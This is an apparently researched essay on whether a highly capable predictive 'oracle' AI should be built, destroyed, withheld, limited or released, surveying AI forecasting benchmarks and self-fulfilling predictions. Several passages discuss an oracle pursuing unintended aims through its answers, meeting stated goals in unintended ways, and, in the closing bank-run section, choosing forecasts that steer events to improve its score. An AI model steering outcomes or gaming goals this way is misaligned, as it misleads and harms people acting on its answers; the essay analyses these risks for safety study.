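# Should a Highly Capable Predictive AI Be Destroyed, Withheld or Used? The Case For and Against Restricting Oracle-Type Systems

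## What is an oracle-type AI, and what could restricting it mean?

An oracle-type AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence that its designers intend to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It does not send emails, spend money or run machinery, and people decide what to do with its answers. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. (Computer scientists also use "oracle" to mean an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given class of problem, and a commenter on the online encyclopedia Arbital complained about the overlap.) The idea keeps coming back because it looks like a simple way to make very capable AI safe. The main early paper on the subject, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still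 be potentially dangerous.

Suppose an oracle could forecast events and human behaviour far better than any person or institution. A finance ministry could learn which banks were about to fail, and a general could learn how the other side would respond to an attack. Whoever had access would gain a great deal of power, so people disagree about whether anyone should have access.

Two separate dangers contribute to that disagreement. The system might pursue aims its designers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, or someone might use a correctly working system to do harm. A remedy for one danger may do nothing about the other. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a predictor that has no preference about the effects of its predictions, as part of a programme called Scientist AI. The paper explicitly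 leaves deliberate misuse of an honest predictor out of scope.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AI into several kinds, which Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may extend far into the future.

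In a city with bad traffic, an oracle tells the council where the jams will be next week, or which junctions to rebuild. A genie, told to clear the ring road, changes the timing of the signals and then waits for another order. A sovereign manages the roads year after year without waiting for orders. Genies and sovereigns are both agents, meaning that they choose actions to bring about outcomes.

Plain software tools and agents also differ in what they do after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool shows the user the result, while an agent carries the action out. Holden Karnofsky drew this distinction in a 2012 argument, which Grace (2014) reproduces in *Superintelligence 16*, and used Google Maps as the example. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and the driver is free to ignore it.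 Karnofsky held that nothing in such a tool amounts to wanting anything, so there is no reason to expect it to trick the user.

"Oracle" describes what a system is allowed to output, while "tool" describes how it works internally. A pocket calculator is both, and Bostrom counts it as an oracle for a very narrow field. But a system with strong preferences about the future, if confined to printing text, would be an oracle without being a tool, so restricting a system's output does not determine how it works internally.

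The distinction between oracles and genies is no clearer. Arbital classifies oracles as a type of genie, which makes sense if answering a question counts as a limited task. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks each kind of system could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle in effect becomes a genie when a council carries out its traffic plan line by line.

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes oracles as systems that answer questions, perhaps at a superhuman level, without goals of their own. But it argues that a current language model answering questions in a world that persists from one answer to the next is itself an agent, whose actions are pieces of text. It has fewer possible actions than a robot, and people find it harder to steer the world with text alone, but these are differences of degree. This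 is why the definition of an oracle refers to what its designers intend. They can close every channel except the answer, through which the system can still affect the world.

### Predictions and problems

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the questions people might ask an oracle into predictions and problems. With a prediction, the user asks what would happen if something were done, such as how unemployment would change if the central bank raised interest rates by one point. With a problem, the user asks how to achieve a result, such as how the government can get unemployment below four per cent by spring.

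An oracle asked to solve a problem, rather than predict the consequences of a given plan, has to search for a plan that meets the asker's goal. Much of the extra usefulness comes from that search, and so does much of the extra risk, because a plan can meet the stated goal in a way that nobody had in mind. For example, an oracle asked how to reduce unemployment might propose changing how statisticians count the unemployed. A more capable oracle may find plans that are further from anything the asker would have thought to rule out.

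LessWrong's entry similarly distinguishes a predictor, which turns a body of data into probabilities for future data, from an advisor, which works out what people ought to do. It places question-answerers between the two but says they may be hard to tell from advisors.

How designers set up the search also matters. A machine can look for a plan that would work if people carried it out, or for a text that would produce the result once people read it. Grace points out that searching for a text rewards persuasion, whereas searching for a plan gives an effective plan a high score even if it sounds terrible and everyone refuses to follow it.

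However, the distinction between predicting and solving problems can fail, because someone can solve a problem using only predictions. A person with a list of a thousand policies can request a conditional forecast for each, which predicts what will happen if the government adopts that policy, and then pick the one with the best forecast. The only remaining safeguard is that a person wrote the list, and a second computer program could write it instead. Any rule that allows predictions but forbids problem-solving has to address this.

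### How to score a forecast

A forecast is a probability for an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. A forecaster who says "70 per cent" is neither right nor wrong on any single occasion, so judging a forecaster means calculating accuracy over a long record of forecasts.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70 per cent if about 70 per cent of the events assigned that probability happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

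The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. A lower score is better. A 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

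The score has a property that matters a good deal for oracles. Say the true probability is *q* and the forecaster announces *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best policy is to announce the probability one believes. If the true probability is 0.7, announcing 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.25, the same as announcing 0.5.

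Training a system on this kind of score therefore seems to favour honesty. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean roughly that a predictor is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so the effects of an answer do not influence which answer it gives. An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong if its data is thin or its starting assumptions are poor.

But the algebra treats *q* as fixed. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, observes that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers. When enough people are influenced, *q* may change, and the simple argument for honesty no longer holds as it stands.

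### The 2005 exchange

People were arguing over who should have access to an oracle before any system existed that could plausibly become one. In December 2005 Michael Wilson, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, where enthusiasts and researchers discussed advanced AI, criticised what Wilson took to be Bostrom's preferred option. Wilson thought an oracle would be hard to build, but much easier than Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed "Friendly AI", whose own goals would be good for humanity.

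Wilson objected to letting people use an oracle, because anyone who asked it for a plan of action would be letting it reshape the world through them. Wilson called it "hopelessly naive" to make an oracle generally available, or even to tell experts that it existed and let them consult it, because misuse would be unavoidable and "some fool" would soon ask for instructions to build a self-improving AI that served the fool's personal goals. Wilson still expected an oracle to reduce the risks of a Friendly AI project if sufficiently moral and cautious researchers built it and used it in secret.

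In *Re: Passive AI*, a reply dated 11 December 2005, Bostrom said he had no settled opinion on which option was best. He agreed that the people asking an oracle questions would be very powerful, and that access would obviously have to be limited so that a terrorist couldn't ask for the best way to destroy the world. But he argued that it would be difficult to put the right people in charge of any first highly capable AI, whatever its design. He compared an oracle with what the same group would otherwise build. An unwise group might ask an oracle dangerous questions, but without one it would presumably go straight to building an unsafe AI that acted on the world directly. It might also be easier to persuade such a group to ask a few wise questions first than to build a friendly AI.

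Wilson and Bostrom disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither wanted open access to an oracle, and neither wanted to destroy it. They differed over secrecy and over what to compare an oracle with. Bostrom's comparison works for a government or company that could build a dangerous agent by itself, but not for the terrorist, who has no such alternative and for whom an oracle would be pure gain. This is presumably why Bostrom insists on limits in the same message.

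The comparison is also dated. Bostrom imagined an oracle in place of a more dangerous machine, but Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to reduce human supervision and push developers towards autonomous agents, even if non-agentic systems prove just as capable. In that case an oracle would exist alongside the agents, and access to it would have to be justified by what it adds, such as advice on making the agents safer.

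### Five options, from never building to release

The possible policies, from most to least restrictive, are never building such a system, destroying it, withholding it, limiting its use, and releasing it. Each policy requires a different justification.

*Never build.* Supporters of this option have to show that the danger begins once the system exists, so that careful handling afterwards comes too late, and that a ban could hold among rivals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the best-known case of this type, though it concerns superintelligent AI in general. According to a review in Lawfare, its thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives, all of which the book leaves open. Applying the case to oracles also requires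 explaining why a system confined to answers would be as dangerous as one that acts. On whether a ban could hold, Genewein and colleagues note that commercial and military competition works against slowing down unilaterally, and that critics of deliberate slowdowns object to delaying advances in medicine and climate science.

Destroying an oracle means deleting a system that already exists. Supporters must show that the system is dangerous even when locked away, since otherwise locking it away would be enough. They must also show how deletion would remove the capability, given backups, stolen copies and rivals who know how to train another. Finally, they must show that deletion is worth losing everything the oracle could have been used for. Few authors argue for destroying an oracle specifically. Even Wilson, who thought public access hopeless, wanted to keep the machine. Anyone making the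 case has to borrow from arguments against building superintelligence at all, or from general worries about concentrated power.

To *withhold* the system, its owners keep it but let nobody use it, or only a few insiders. This was Wilson's position. It depends on the insiders staying trustworthy, on the secret being kept, and on a small group with superhuman foresight being less of a threat than a large one. One clear advantage over the other choices is that the owners can still decide later to destroy the system or to use it.

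Limiting an oracle means letting people use it under rules about who may ask, what they may ask or how the system answers. In his reply, Bostrom leans toward this option. Its supporters need rules that are enforceable against clever, well-funded users, and some reason to think that users can't combine permitted answers to work out a forbidden one. They must also say who would write the rules, because that body would gain much of the power the rules were meant to contain.

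Under *release*, anyone may put questions to the system or, in the strongest version, download its trained parameters and run it privately. Supporters have to show that people can defend themselves against the resulting misuse, and that spreading the advantage widely is safer than leaving it with a few. They need to be more certain of this to justify publishing the parameters, because a company that has misjudged the risks can withdraw a web service but cannot take back published parameters.

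## How well can AI forecast events and human behaviour?

All five options concern a system that forecasts far better than any person or institution, and no such system exists as of late 2026. On short-term questions about public events, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human ones, and much faster and cheaper. The evidence that AI can predict the effects of a decision is weaker. Models of individual people capture only a small part of what makes one person different from another.

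### ForecastBench

The usual human standard for judging AI forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, these experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people with much better records and called them superforecasters. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose ForecastBench project continually compares AI systems with superforecasters.

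The organisers publish 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, software writes half of them from public data series. One of these "dataset questions" was whether the Philippines would see more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. The other half, the "market questions", come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Nobody knows the answers when the questions are published, so a model cannot have memorised them.

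Forecasters who take part at different times answer questions of varying difficulty, so the organisers adjust the scores to account for this. For market questions, they compare the forecaster's squared error with that of the market price. For dataset questions, they use a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. The market and dataset scores count equally.

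According to Harford, superforecasters score 68.9 on the resulting index and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people score 62.8, and general-purpose language models without special tuning a little over 61. The index is a rescaled Brier score, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √*B*),

where *B* is the average Brier score after the adjustment for difficulty. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 50, and a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100. Working backwards, 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 to about 0.138. A score of 68.9 does not mean that superforecasters get 69 per cent of questions right. Someone would earn it by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that then happened and 31.1 per cent to everything that did not.

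Unlike the Brier score, the rescaled index does not reward people for stating what they believe. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it did, but the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error after a reader questioned the claim. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the gap in percentage points between forecast and outcome. A person who thinks an event 70 per cent likely can expect 58 points for saying so and 70 for claiming certainty. The order of the leaderboard is unaffected, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index. But training an oracle on the index question by question would teach it to overstate its confidence.

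The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters dates from July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison between superforecasters and the best system, from the company Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41 per cent of the time. This result is consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often concern one-off events with no long data series.

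### How an AI forecaster works

Most of these systems combine a general-purpose language model with a program that guides it through a long research process. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), published by the hedge fund Bridgewater, describes one such system in unusual detail. Several copies of the model research a question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has already found. Another copy reads their reasoning, runs further searches to settle their disagreements, and gives a combined probability.

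The last step moves that probability further from 50 per cent, because language models hedge and may answer 60 per cent when 85 would be right. Alur and colleagues also found that single runs were unstable, since one run might miss a key article, and that a simple average of many runs was hard to improve on.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, arguing in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that human judgment is often a substitute for analysis that nobody has time to do. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

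### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the parity claim about a week after it appeared. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but its main complaint is sound. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer new questions every fortnight. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better than individuals, and they had little opportunity to update their forecasts. An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, reported an average of about eight forecasters per question, compared with 16 or more in the company's ordinary work. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable each year, and planned a new round with superforecasters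 for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives another reason to ignore small gaps. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. A gap of a tenth of a point, like the one between 68.8 and 68.9, is therefore no evidence about who forecasts better.

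The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. In its *FutureEval* (2026) tournaments, developers enter their own forecasting bots and compete for prizes. For the spring 2026 season, Metaculus gave ten professional forecasters three days to answer each of 99 questions. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten strongest bots by their results on other questions, then combined the forecasts on each side into a team forecast. For an event that happens, the bots' score is

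100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

which is negative if the bots thought the event less likely than the professionals did.

In mid-2025 the bots were 20.03 points behind the professionals, and Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001, so luck was not a plausible explanation. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of that size means that the bots typically assigned about 18 per cent less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, or about a quarter of one per cent. The p-value was 0.935, so the result is not evidence that either group was better. Almost all of the narrowing had happened by spring 2026, when the gap was 1.25 points.

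This weakens part of Good Judgment's reply, which quoted Metaculus as saying that professionals had led every quarterly competition "by a large margin". But only the best bots have caught up. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals in the summer, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

### Can AI beat the market?

A market price combines the views of many informed people, so it is harder to beat than an individual's forecast. Market prices also make ForecastBench scores harder to interpret, because entrants to the main leaderboard are given a recent price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied these prices. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

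Dominus calculated how much copying the market price improves a forecaster's score. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the price, barely above the score for always answering 50 per cent. When given the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.93 by repeating it unchanged. Dominus then compared 527 entrants, human and machine, with the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

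The test was slightly harsh on entrants because it compared their forecasts with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they saw. Cassi and the superforecasters would have had a larger lead over the older price. The conclusion would probably be the same for the great majority of entrants.

Researchers disagree about whether AI forecasts add information to prediction market prices. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covered 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that the models' contribution stayed near zero as model size increased, while superforecasters contributed far more in the only round with data on them. Alur and colleagues got a more favourable result on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets. Their system was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.1258 compared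 with 0.1106, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

Access to news probably explains much of the difference. Alur and colleagues compared versions of their system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench:

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Language model, no search or price | 0.116 |
| Language model with the price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
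| Language model with search | 0.085 |
| Language model with search and the price | 0.075 |

This test took place after the events had happened, so a search could have given away the answer. An estimated 1.65 per cent of search results did contain later information.

An AI system that relies on market prices might forecast much worse where no market exists. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions but did not beat it. The explanation it generated for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Many of the questions that would give an oracle's owner power have no public market, such as how an enemy will respond to a secret military plan.

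Some companies nevertheless report large trading profits. Scott Alexander's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a claim by Preseen's founder that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another company, FutureSearch, says its AI beat the stock market by 25 per cent with a portfolio whose returns were designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

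An AI can make profits like these without forecasting much better than a good human, because it can check hundreds of small markets every week and bet on the mispriced ones. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. Such reports may also overrepresent successes, since people whose bots lost money have less reason to tell a blogger.

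### "What if" questions and AI itself

Most tests of AI forecasting use questions about whether something will happen. A government consulting an oracle would more often want a conditional forecast, such as what will happen to crime if it cuts the police budget. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but would not guess how they compared with an average clever person. A new test was under way.

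Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80 per cent of the time if the economy is weak and 20 per cent if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a later recession is 60 per cent if the economy was weak and 10 per cent if it was strong. The correct forecast is then a 50 per cent chance of recession if the opposition wins and 20 per cent if the government wins. A voter might conclude that the opposition causes recessions, although in this example the winner makes no difference.

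To find the causal effect, a forecaster has to hold the background conditions fixed. If *z* stands for the state of the economy before the vote, the chance of a recession if voters install the opposition is

Σ P(recession | opposition wins, *z*) × P(*z*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the economy. This gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35 per cent, and the same for the government. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which would be an absurd amount of work for a person and a small extra cost for an AI. At least one company does something similar. However, the method only works if the list includes every important condition that affects both the choice and the result.

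The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, because nobody can rerun a real event such as an election to check a claim about cause and effect. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times to measure its true effect. The experiment may show how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, although success in a game would not prove that a system can judge the effects of real policies.

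AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress, something that anyone deciding whether to restrict a powerful AI would want to forecast. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but AI solved one in September. Alexander says both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI every year, though some experts doubt that the problem is systematic.

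There is also little evidence on how well AI forecasts the distant future. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but most of the questions with known answers cover short periods. Its questions are all yes-or-no, and the AI does not write them. Good Judgment says that AI systems still struggle to write clear questions about complicated subjects.

### Predicting individual people

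Forecasting what one person will do requires getting that person's quirks right, whereas an election forecaster can rely on individual quirks cancelling out across millions of voters.

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, showed how hard it was to predict people's lives before large language models. The 160 teams had data from a study of more than 4,000 American families, which had recorded nearly 13,000 variables from a child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. Each team was scored on how much of the variation between families it predicted, where 0 means no better than giving every family the average and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical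 model with four variables did almost as well.

Language models have since made progress on narrower tasks. Marcel Binz and colleagues described one called Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They then tested it on participants whose data had not been used in training. Centaur predicted each choice from the instructions and what the person had done so far. The typical probability it gave to the person's actual choice was 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for psychologists' specialised models (average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44 and 0.56). These were simple choices in laboratory tasks.

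In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular people by interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and giving the transcripts to a language model. The simulations matched 69 per cent of the participants' answers to a large social survey. Participants matched only 81 per cent of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the paper rates the simulations as 85 per cent as accurate as the participants. Simulations based only on basic facts such as age, sex and political views scored about 71 per cent on that scale.

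A broader test in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Detailed personal data helped to show how people differed but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

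The high and low figures are compatible. If nine people in ten say yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 90 per cent of the time, yet cannot identify the person who says no. Predicting which official will take a bribe requires identifying the exception. These studies used models that are now old, and newer models may do better. But the studies mostly measured answers to surveys and experiments, and they did not show participants forecasts of their own behaviour. Seeing a forecast might have changed how participants behaved.

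### What limits any predictor

Even an ideal forecaster would fall well short of 100 on ForecastBench's index, because a forecaster who gives an uncertain event's true probability *q* still has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). If every question had a true probability of 70 per cent, the best possible index would be about 54. Superforecasters' 68.9 may therefore be closer to the best achievable score than it appears.

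Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. The results so far do not settle this, since AI would reach human level whether the limit on accuracy is close to that level or far above it. Alur and colleagues improved on market prices by combining them with an AI's forecasts, which suggests that the prices left some room for improvement. In July 2026 Alexander expected the answer to become clear within two years.

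Chaos in physical systems limits some forecasts, because small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially (Heninger and Johnson, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, 2023). If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages do better. Long-run statistics can still be predictable. For example, people can know that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on 14 July. Individual neurons can also behave chaotically, but nobody has established how much unpredictability this adds to human behaviour.

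Unpredictability protects people less than it may seem to. A reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson observed that an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from places where its path is hard to predict. Another suggested asking an oracle for plans that don't depend on forecasting the unpredictable parts. For example, an oracle could recommend a sea wall without predicting which day a storm will come.

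Missing data is a less fixed limit, because the AI's owner can sometimes obtain more. Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why their lives had been so hard to predict. In a 2024 paper, they concluded that researchers should expect many such outcomes to remain unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms, partly because important events happen after the data is collected. Still, a state or company that could read private messages would have information that no forecaster in these tests had, and its predictions might be considerably better.

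Rare events are hard to forecast and hard to use for testing forecasters. Suppose the true chance of a certain kind of war is 1 per cent a year, and one oracle says 1 per cent while another says 3. The better oracle's average advantage in Brier score is (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 per question, but luck typically moves the difference on each question by about 0.004. It would take roughly 400 independent cases for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. There are not 400 comparable cases of nuclear war or of the arrival of superhuman AI, so an oracle's excellent record on elections would be weak evidence that it can be trusted on these questions.

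### Which capabilities does the case for restriction need?

The strongest arguments for destroying or withholding an oracle depend on its owner being able to foresee what others cannot. In published tests, no AI has had that kind of lead over the best human forecasters. The owner would also need good forecasts of each plan's effects to choose between plans, and in some cases reliable predictions about particular rivals or officials. AI forecasters have not yet shown that they can provide either.

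AI systems already provide expert-level forecasts in bulk. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it consulted 212 sources and answered in five minutes, for $8. A team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. An organisation could buy 10,000 such forecasts for $80,000 and act on opportunities that its rivals had no time to examine, even if no single forecast was better than a good human's. The case for rules on use can start from this advantage without assuming superhuman accuracy.

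The more dangerous capabilities could arrive quickly. In about a year, the bots on Metaculus went from clearly worse than the professionals to statistically indistinguishable from them. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

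## Can a forecast change the outcome it describes?

When a traffic service reports that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and the route fills up, which makes the forecast less accurate. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch and the prediction more likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on such effects, gives both examples. Forecasting tests mostly avoid the problem because hardly anyone acts on the answers, but governments, investors and voters would act on the answers of an oracle they trusted.

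The reaction function *f* describes this influence. If someone announces a forecast of *p*, then *f*(*p*) is the true probability of the event once people have heard it. When nobody reacts, *f* is flat. A forecast is self-consistent if

*f*(*p*) = *p*,

which means that it is still correct after people have read it and acted on it.

Suppose a city has a 40 per cent chance of a water shortage, but its residents use less water when they hear a warning. If announcing a risk of *p* changes the true risk to *f*(*p*) = 0.4 − 0.3*p*, announcing 40 per cent cuts the true risk to 28 per cent, which makes the forecast wrong. Announcing 31 per cent leaves the true risk at about 31 per cent, so that forecast is self-consistent.

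### Can a public prediction be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He said any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. The philosopher Karl Popper raised a similar doubt and called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect".

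Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied in 1954 with proofs that a correct public prediction exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. The graph of *f* has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast is self-consistent where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two values are equal there. The curve must start on or above the diagonal, because a probability cannot be less than 0, and end on or below it, because a probability cannot be more than 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

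This proof does not apply to a population that always defies the forecast. If voters elect a candidate whenever the forecast gives her a chance of 50 per cent or less, and reject her whenever it gives her more, then *f* is 1 up to 50 per cent and 0 above it, so every announcement is wrong. This result depends on the jump in *f* at 50 per cent. If voters defied the forecast more gradually, with *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, an announcement of 50 per cent would be correct.

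Even a small jump in how the outcome responds to a forecast can make an exactly correct forecast impossible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example in which the outcome is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 per cent and one point below any higher forecast. Every announced forecast is therefore wrong, but only by one point.

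*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics consider continuous reaction functions so unrealistic for societies that the 1954 result hardly ever holds. Reactions do jump when people act at a fixed threshold, as in Perdomo's example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cut-off. In a large crowd, people's cut-offs differ, which should smooth the combined reaction, but this smoothing would not occur if an oracle advised a single finance minister.

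Perdomo shows that a forecaster can handle the jumps by choosing forecasts at random. In the one-point example, the forecaster announces either 50 per cent or slightly more, with equal probability. The errors cancel, so the average forecast matches how often the event happens. A learning algorithm can find such a mixture without knowing *f* in advance, however irregular *f* is. But it learns from many forecasts of the same kind, so it helps little with a one-off event such as a war.

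The resulting forecasts can also be useless. Forecasts of about 50 per cent have an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as those of a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50 per cent. In the same example, announcing 0 per cent makes the true probability 1 per cent and gives an expected score of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor of social events has to steer them as well as describe them, since people predict disease in order to cure it. It is alarming for an oracle to do this, because its score would determine which way it steered events.

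### Election forecasts and turnout

In his paper, Simon considered how a forecast could move voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect).

A change in French law made it possible to measure such effects. Before the change, voters in some overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had already revealed the result. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton et al., 2015) compared elections before and after the change and estimated that knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner.

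An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast published a week before the vote. In experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that ordinary probability forecasts made people more certain of an election's outcome, confused many of them, and reduced turnout.

Forecasts can therefore change what voters do, but this does not show how often they change who wins. Some supporters of the leading candidate may become complacent and stay at home, while other voters switch to that candidate because they expect a win, and the two effects can cancel out. The French overseas territories contain only a small share of the electorate, so even a large change in their turnout would rarely affect a national result. Publishing a forecast may have fairly little effect on who wins an election. It is likely to have a larger effect on events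 that depend directly on what people expect, such as a run on a bank.

### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose an oracle publishes the risk that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 30 per cent or less, depositors stay calm and the true risk is 5 per cent. If it announces more than 30 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the true risk is 98 per cent. The oracle could honestly announce either 5 or 98 per cent, because each figure matches the risk that results from announcing it.

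The expected Brier score of any announcement is (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)). For four possible announcements, this gives:

| Announced risk | True risk afterwards | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.1100 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.2500 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

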